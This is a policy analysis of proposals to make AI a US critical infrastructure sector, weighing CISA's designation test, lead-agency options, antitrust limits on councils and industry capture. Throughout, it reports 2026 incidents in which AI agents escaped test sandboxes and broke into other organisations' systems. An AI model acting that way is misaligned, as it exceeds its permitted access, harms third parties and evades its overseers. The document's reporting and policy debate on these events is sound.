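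Export controls usually govern the transfer of goods and technology to foreign countries or people, but Fable 5's customers used it remotely, and the model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its cloud providers controlled. Lawyers therefore questioned whether the department had the authority to issue the directive and whether it had followed a proper process, according to VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*, which cites an analysis in the legal journal Just Security. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days and before a court could resolve the question. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

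Anthropic agreed in the settlement to look for security risks, work on standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Noqta (2026), a technology site. The last promise sounds like a reporting duty, but the public summary gives no deadline for reports and leaves unclear whether the promise covers Anthropic's own agents. At least one of the intrusions in Anthropic's own tests had already happened when it made the promise, but nobody at the company knew.

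### Criticism in Washington and the calls for compulsory reporting

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, executives at other AI companies asked it to release more details. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report when its review was complete, according to Fortune (2026). On 31 July, Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, asked in a letter how companies could make their test environments more secure and be more open about them.

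OpenAI published its report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent review of the agents' behaviour, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and accused OpenAI of withholding important details and giving the independent reviewers too little information (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI answered that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account. Its report is unusually open about the technical events, with a timeline to the minute and an admission of several missed warnings, but it gives much less detail about which authorities the company contacted and when.

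Other critics blamed the government. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said Trump had been "AWOL" because he believed the owners of AI companies were on his side. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained of "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and officials, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026). The White House said at the time that it was monitoring the situation.

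On 2 December the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the agents' attacks. Morgan Plummer of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to make developers report serious incidents to federal regulators. Three members of Congress from both parties had already published an outline of a bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would make developers publish safety frameworks, set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers, and pay civil penalties for violations, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

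Eric Burlison, a Republican member of the committee, first asked where existing laws fall short. He cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which makes people criminally liable only if they intended to enter a computer without authorisation. In many of these cases, no human had asked the agent to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another non-profit, argued that people had designed the sandboxes and supervised the tests, so the law could hold them to a standard of reasonable care.

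Chilson's approach could make developers more careful with their tests without a new regulator. But victims and agencies can enforce a duty of care only after they learn of a breach. The three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, so they could not have sued until Anthropic came forward.

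## Proposals to designate AI as critical infrastructure

On 20 August 2026, a month after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the president to make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. Other proposals would create a sector for data centres or include AI developers in the existing system. Most of the proposals aim to protect AI companies from attackers and would do less about AI agents attacking other organisations, the problem that the incidents of 2026 exposed.

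### The August 2026 proposal

*The Invisible Backbone*, by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of Americans for Responsible Innovation, defines the AI sector as everything whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems, including companies, buildings and equipment. The sector has four parts: the developers with their models and software, the data centres that run the models, the companies that design and make AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI services to customers. Power lines and fibre-optic cables also count when a company builds them specifically for AI computing.

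Kelly and Maksimov argue that banks, utilities and the armed forces increasingly rely on a few companies' models, so one attack could damage many services at once. They also describe attacks with no close equivalent in ordinary software. An attacker could corrupt a developer's training data, steal a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), or train a copy of the model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a method called distillation.

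Under one proposal, the president would designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector in a national security memorandum. The memorandum would appoint a sector risk management agency (SRMA) for AI, which would write security standards with other agencies and AI companies. The government would identify the AI companies whose failure would do the most damage, and intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector. The SRMA could also use the Defense Production Act, government financing and faster permits to secure supplies and speed up construction.

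Congress would tell CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, computer and staff security of AI data centres. The task force would then develop enforceable standards with the companies. Congress would also fund research grants for security technology through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The published text proposes "an AI-specific" SRMA but does not name an agency. CyberScoop, which had early access to the text, reported that the proposal would have CISA lead on cyber threats, and Maksimov defended that choice in an interview. She cited CISA's legal mission, its experience managing eight other sectors and its work on security problems that cross industries. She also wanted an agency already equipped to coordinate across the government, because AI will be present in finance, energy and public services.

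Kelly and Maksimov say designation would bring the sector under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Designation would achieve less than this suggests. In February 2026, CISA was still working on the rule that will decide which companies must report. Large developers may be covered even without designation, since the information technology sector already includes software developers and service providers. The law also deals with incidents that a company suffers, so it fits a break-in at OpenAI better than a case where OpenAI's agents break into someone else's systems.

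### The alternatives to an AI sector

| Option | Who decides | Who joins | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sector | The president, or Congress by law | Developers, data centres, chip makers and delivery platforms | A lead agency, paired councils, a sector risk plan and priority for federal help |
| Data-centre sector | The president, or Congress by law | Companies that run data centres | The same benefits for buildings and equipment |
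| Place in the information technology sector | The president for a formal subsector; CISA for seats on a council | Frontier AI developers | An existing lead agency and council |
| Companies added one by one through ANCHOR-CI | CISA's director | Companies that the director chooses | Confidential meetings with officials |
| AI-ISAC without designation | DHS, with the Commerce Department and the national cyber director | Companies that choose to join | Warnings about threats |
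| No change | Nobody | Companies that use the existing channels | Testing agreements, Gold Eagle and talks with CISA |

Proposals for a data-centre sector have drawn the most interest in Congress. Andy Ogles, who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, told a hearing in 2026 that the current framework does not make clear which agency should work with the industry or lead the response to an attack on a data centre. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 per cent of the American market. Data centres also face physical attacks, such as Iran's on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

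A sector made up of data centers would be fairly easy to define. But a developer that rents computing power would have no seat on the sector's council, even though its model might be the most valuable thing in the building. Guarding the buildings would also leave security gaps. Matt Wyckhouse, founder of the security company Finite State, told ClearanceJobs that a serious compromise could begin much earlier, with a vulnerable component or a manipulated update from a supplier. He wants operators to prove what technology they use and where it came from, which is the kind of assurance that security companies sell.

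AI developers may fit most easily into the information technology sector. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects the government to cover frontier models one day, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. DHS already leads the information technology sector, so the president would not have to choose a new SRMA. Johnson took the same approach when he placed elections inside the government facilities sector. The arrangement could also start informally, since DHS's 2021 review found that there was no agreed definition of a subsector and that some sectors used working groups.

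ANCHOR-CI is quicker still. Hayden told CyberScoop that it lets CISA call meetings on new threats at short notice and lets the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Developers could also share an industry council with cloud providers. Neither step would give AI its own SRMA, and a later director could remove the added companies. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, said it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would work better than the arrangements the administration had scrapped.

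An AI-ISAC would need no decision by the president, but it could only pass on warnings, and the government is not known to have opened one. CISA could still help AI companies even if the list of sectors stayed the same. Acting director Nick Andersen wants to concentrate on particular systems instead of whole industries, which he has described as protecting the "crown jewels". In MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*, he said agencies and selected operators would write joint action plans for recovering quickly after an attack. CISA could write such a plan with an AI developer now if it judged the company important enough.

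### CISA's test applied to frontier AI developers

No law defines a sector. CISA proposed a test in the 2021 review, which it prepared for DHS. The test has five questions, which Kelly and Maksimov condense into four by combining the first two:

1. Is the proposed sector a logical collection of assets, systems or networks that provides a common function to the economy, government or society?
2. Could disrupting it have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety?
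3. Does it face risks that existing mechanisms and policies do not fully address?
4. Do its main organisations need to maintain a partnership beyond any they already have?

CISA would recommend designation only if the answer to every question was yes. It would first consult the industry and other agencies, and it expected the discussion might produce several alternatives.

#### A common function

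Frontier AI developers form a fairly coherent group. A handful of companies make similar products, which customers in many industries use for the same kinds of work, such as writing software and analysing documents. The wider sector in the August proposal is less coherent. A chip factory, a data centre and a research laboratory belong to one supply chain but do different jobs, and hardware manufacturers already have a place in the information technology sector. The phrase "primary purpose" is also hard to apply to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also have many other businesses. CISA would have to decide whether to include all of each company or only its AI business.

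Andersen doubts that AI is infrastructure. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he described it as something that critical infrastructure makes possible. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said, giving communications networks and data centres as examples. But the electric grid also depends on other infrastructure, such as gas pipelines, and is still considered critical. The legal definition of critical infrastructure covers virtual systems, and the only test is what would happen if they stopped working.

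#### A debilitating disruption

There is good evidence that people use AI widely. Kelly and Maksimov cite a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week, and a 2025 survey in which 51 per cent of professional programmers said they used AI tools daily. The armed forces have used AI to help choose targets in Iran. In July 2025 an attacker planted malicious instructions in an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running.

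Frequent use does not show that essential services would stop without AI. Some of the proposal's examples also have little to do with frontier developers. Banks, for instance, have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, starting long before today's general-purpose models existed. A footnote cites a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 60 per cent of the organisations surveyed had evaluated business-grade generative AI tools but only 5 per cent had put them into regular use. The share using them regularly has probably risen since.

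The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the nearest thing to a real test of whether losing frontier models would disrupt essential services. The public argument was about the government's legal authority, not about failing hospitals or utilities. But the suspension was an easy test, because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

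The danger of an AI failure depends on how the customer uses the model. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts a bank, where a failure might produce an unneeded fraud alert, with a water or electricity utility, where a failed AI control system could cut off supplies. An outage at one developer would probably not be debilitating for the country today. But CISA asks whether a disruption *could* be, and a simultaneous failure of several models that the armed forces and software companies rely on might meet that standard.

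#### Gaps in existing arrangements

AI developers meet this part of the test most clearly because no federal regulator examines them or requires them to report dangerous incidents. Kelly and Maksimov contrast AI with space, where the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already have authority over many systems.

That comparison is only partly right. Kelly and Maksimov also quote officials who said in 2024 that a separate space sector made little sense because space was already part of "many different sectors". The same is true of AI, as they stress throughout their own argument. Designation also would not fill the biggest gap, which is the lack of any power to inspect or direct developers.

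#### A need for partnership

The summer's incidents support the case for a closer partnership, since an earlier warning from OpenAI could have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests sooner. The Frontier Model Forum cannot provide that partnership alone because it has no government side.

Kelly and Maksimov ask whether the sector "would meaningfully benefit" from coordination. This test is easier to meet than CISA's, which was whether the main organisations need something beyond their existing arrangements. An industry council under ANCHOR-CI or a working AI-ISAC might meet that need. Developers probably need a better partnership with the government, but the evidence does not show that they need their own sector to get one.

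### Protecting AI systems and protecting the public from them

The legal definition of critical infrastructure is based on the effects of the "incapacity or destruction" of systems and assets. It therefore gives the government a reason to protect an AI company from hackers, saboteurs and power cuts. If a working model breaks into a hospital's network, the definition covers the attack only because the hospital is also critical infrastructure.

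The proposals often mix these two aims. Kelly and Maksimov begin with Claude Mythos Preview, which they describe as a tool attackers could use against hospitals and utilities and as a model foreign adversaries would want to copy. Their recommendations mostly address the second danger. Securing Anthropic's data centres would make Mythos harder to steal but would not affect what a paying customer or the model itself might do.

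Other sectors have the same problem and often handle it with separate bodies. The owners of nuclear power plants have a sector council for security and preparedness, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protects people from the reactors and can order an operator to shut one down. An AI sector would have a council but no regulator comparable to the commission.

| Council function | Protecting AI systems from attack | Protecting the public from a harmful AI system |
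|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | Developers learn of stolen passwords, poisoned data and new ways past safeguards | Developers learn that another company's agents have escaped, if that company recognises and reports it |
| Intelligence briefings | Officials describe what foreign hackers want | Little use, because the developer usually knows its model better than the government does |
| Exercises | Companies practise restoring service after an attack | Companies practise shutting a model down and telling victims |
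| Free security tests | CISA looks for ways into a developer's network | The same testers could look for ways out of a sandbox |
| Sector risk plan | Companies and officials agree on priorities for defence | Useful only if the plan includes harm that members' own products cause |
| Orders to members | None | None |

Exercises are probably the most underrated item in the table. In 2026 OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue. Regular practice with officials could have settled in advance who calls CISA and who decides to stop a test. A council could run these exercises without new legal power, and members would not have to reveal how their models work.

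Protecting the public can also conflict with keeping AI running, and dangerous models will become harder to withdraw as AI becomes more critical. In the 2021 review, CISA wrote that the ideal SRMA would be the one most committed to keeping its sector "secure, resilient, and operational". Suppose a widely used model turned out to help people attack power stations. The safest response might be to switch it off, but hospitals and banks that depended on it would lose a service the SRMA was supposed to protect.

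The American AI Security Act would address the danger to the public more directly, without creating a sector. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in Congress on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release, and again before deploying a substantially changed version. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

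The bill goes much further than the voluntary framework of June 2026, but it might not have prevented that summer's break-ins, which happened during testing. A review before release could come too late to prevent that kind of accident unless the regulations also covered internal testing.

### Whether a council could withdraw a member's model

Suppose five developers sit on a council, and one of them sells a model whose agents keep breaking into other organisations' systems. The company says it can fix the problem while the model stays on sale, but the other four want the model withdrawn.

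The council could recommend the withdrawal but not order it, because no SCC can compel a member to do anything. If the company refused, the other four could try to force it to comply, for example by agreeing to stop doing business with any cloud provider that hosts the model. That would expose them to antitrust claims, since competitors would be acting together to drive a rival's product off the market.

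Safety concerns would not be a reliable antitrust defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low prices might lead to unsafe buildings. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), it refused antitrust immunity to a steel manufacturer that had helped pack a private safety body's meeting to keep a rival's plastic product out of the electrical code. Designation would not change these rules. The 2015 information-sharing law would not help either, because it protects the exchange of cyber threat data and expressly does not permit boycotts.

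The four companies would also have mixed motives. They could expect to win customers if the fifth company's model were withdrawn, so that company would have good reason to doubt that they were acting out of concern for safety. Each of the four would also know that the next vote might be about its own model, which could make the council reluctant to recommend withdrawal even when the danger was obvious.

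The council's members could lawfully get part of the same result. Each developer could publish the conditions under which it would withdraw its own model, and the council could compare these commitments and point out gaps. The members could also give officials evidence of the danger and ask them to act, since antitrust law generally allows competitors to petition the government together. The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements, sponsored by the government, that give them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to take a product off the market would be new, and a court might decide that Congress meant it for a different purpose.

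The government would then need a legal power that is harder to dispute than the export controls it used against Anthropic. Even a clear power would not reach every model, because if a developer has published a model's weights, downloaded copies stay in use after the model is withdrawn from sale.

The council's most realistic role is therefore to prepare the decision, which would remain with the developer or the government. Its members could agree on what evidence to collect, whom to warn and how customers could move to another supplier.

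### The developers' position

Public debate over an AI sector has mostly involved non-profits, security companies and former officials. Neither CyberScoop's article on the August proposal nor ClearanceJobs' article on the data-centre hearing quotes a frontier developer. GovCIO Media mentions calls from some industries to treat AI as critical infrastructure but does not name the companies.

Developers have taken positions on related questions. Pendleton and colleagues note that prominent AI laboratories have called for slowing the development of their own most advanced models and have suggested that more oversight might be needed. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December that included OpenAI and the communications company Comcast. The discussion included calls for closer cooperation between AI developers and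 infrastructure operators. These calls are weak evidence of support for designation, because such cooperation could take place in a new sector, in an ANCHOR-CI council or in neither.

Developers would have reasons to welcome a sector, which could bring them free security help, intelligence about foreign hackers and, under the August proposal, faster construction permits. They might also worry that voluntary standards would later become binding, as the aerospace industry did when it opposed a space sector. Supporters of designation often try to address this worry. Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data security company Rubrik, argued in an SC Media commentary that the government should designate AI at once but should not use the label as a "regulatory hammer". He wanted it to bring resources and shared expectations about recovery, a subject in which Rubrik has a commercial interest.

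### The case for a sector

The best argument for designation is that many industries depend on the same few models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many organisations relying on one model or algorithm, so that they can all fail in the same way at once. A flaw in a widely used model could affect a bank, a software company and a government department on the same day. Each would see only its own problem, but a council with government members might recognise the common cause.

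AI companies also depend on other sectors. Kelly and Maksimov note that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and that the large transformers serving them can take months or years to replace. An AI sector council could plan for power outages with the electricity council, whose members would have to choose which customers to reconnect first after an attack on the grid.

Utilities connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. In their Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues warn that AI could repeat this pattern with higher stakes, because companies may also replace the staff who could have taken over when a system failed. They recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies apply established methods of managing new technology in critical systems now, before it becomes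 too expensive to reverse course.

But a new sector would not make anyone less dependent on a particular model. A water utility can reduce its dependence by keeping a second supplier, or staff who can run the plant by hand, and its own SRMA can encourage both. The Congressional Research Service describes this approach to infrastructure as making any single component of a system less critical. Kolasky, one of the Carnegie authors, expects the government eventually to designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also told CyberScoop that every sector will have to understand how it uses AI and what it depends on. The argument from concentration therefore supports more work in all 16 existing sectors at least as strongly as it supports creating a seventeenth.

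Supporters can reply that an AI sector would give the other 16 sectors a single point of contact. If a flaw in one model affected hospitals and power companies, an SRMA for AI could collect questions from those sectors' SRMAs and send back one answer. Otherwise, each SRMA would have to approach the developer separately. This is an advantage, though a cross-sector council under ANCHOR-CI could provide some of it.

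### The case against a sector

Hayden predicts a bureaucratic turf war over who would lead an AI sector. CyberScoop noted that the Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles than CISA in the Trump administration's AI policy. CISA's own 2021 review advised choosing between qualified agencies on three grounds, and no agency clearly wins on all of them:

| Candidate | Technical expertise in AI | Trust of the industry | Resources |
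|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Stronger on networks than on models | Long experience with sector councils | Rebuilding after losing about a third of its staff |
| Commerce Department | Its testing centre had evaluated models more than 40 times by May 2026 | Agreements with five developers, but it also ordered Anthropic to restrict two models | No permanent legal basis for the testing centre |
| Treasury | Limited, apart from the Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Strong ties with banks | No specific request for Gold Eagle money in the 2027 budget |

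Maksimov's case for CISA is persuasive for attacks on AI companies, and Kolasky agreed that the agency was well placed to lead. The Commerce Department's testers know more about what the models can do. Two departments could share the lead, as they do in transport, but CISA complained in 2021 that neither the law nor the presidential directive explained how this should work. CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term, according to CyberScoop's coverage of Nick Andersen, and the president's choice, Michael LoSapio, could meet resistance.

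The existing sectors also give little assurance that a new one would work. Kolasky warned against adding a sector and telling it to function like the other 16, which he said were "all over the place". CSC 2.0 (2023) judged that the federal agencies running the system were inadequately organised, funded and focused. In February 2022, GAO found that the SRMAs for only three of the 16 sectors had determined how widely companies in their sectors had adopted the government's main cybersecurity framework, while those for four others had taken first steps towards doing so.

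Supporters could answer that AI resembles the sectors whose councils worked better, which already had strong trade associations and a specific threat. Frontier AI developers already have the Frontier Model Forum, and each has model weights that foreign governments would like to steal. These conditions favour a council that protects AI companies from theft, but they would help less with members' own accidents, which concern a company's lawyers more than its competitors.

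CISA also worried in 2021 that an unnecessarily large number of sectors could fragment the government's work. The United States already had far more sectors than the average country in a 2018 international survey. Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022) reported that CISA had suggested merging some existing sectors in the same review that raised the idea of new ones.

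#### A label without capacity

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs complained to ClearanceJobs about Washington's habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". If agencies such as CISA lose capacity while data centres become more important, he said, policymakers "trade substance for ceremony". His criticism of data centre policy applies equally to an AI sector. The election subsector, for example, kept its designation in 2025 but lost most of the services that had made it useful.

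Krell thought designation could help if it produced clear ownership and a working plan for incidents too large for a company's customer support. Doc McConnell of Finite State saw value in sharing risks and resources, but said designation would not improve security without clear outcomes and commitments.

Money for CISA may be easier to find than it was in 2025. MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators recommended about $2.68 billion for the agency for fiscal year 2027, along with protections for its staffing. But Andersen has said that the government cannot protect every system equally, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk*. Without extra money, officials would have to move people from work on water or hospitals to staff an AI sector, and AI companies are much better able to pay for their own security than small water utilities are.

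#### Industry capture

An AI council would consist of a few very rich companies advising the government in private on rules for their own industry. They could favour security standards that they already meet and that smaller developers could not afford. They could also define a reportable incident so narrowly that sandbox escapes would not count.

The August proposal increases this risk because the SRMA would both help write security standards for AI companies and use financing and faster permits to help them build. An agency that had promised to speed up a developer's new data centre would find it awkward to announce that the developer had failed an audit. Kelly and Maksimov want the SRMA to do both because they see the industry's growth and its security as national interests, but a regulator and a promoter need different relationships with the companies.

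Trump's choice of LoSapio could raise similar questions, because he comes from Palantir, which supplies the armed forces with an AI system for military command. If the Senate confirms him, he would also control membership of the ANCHOR-CI councils, whether or not the president creates a sector.

The best reply to the worry about capture is that the companies already have private access to the government. Six of them signed the White House Accord with the president in September, and outsiders had no formal role in the discussions. A sector would at least add a GCC, on which agencies that protect hospitals, banks and utilities could question the developers together. CISA's director could also appoint smaller developers and companies that use the models. Whether these changes made the council less prone to capture would depend largely on whom the director chose and whether CISA published the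 advice it received on rules.
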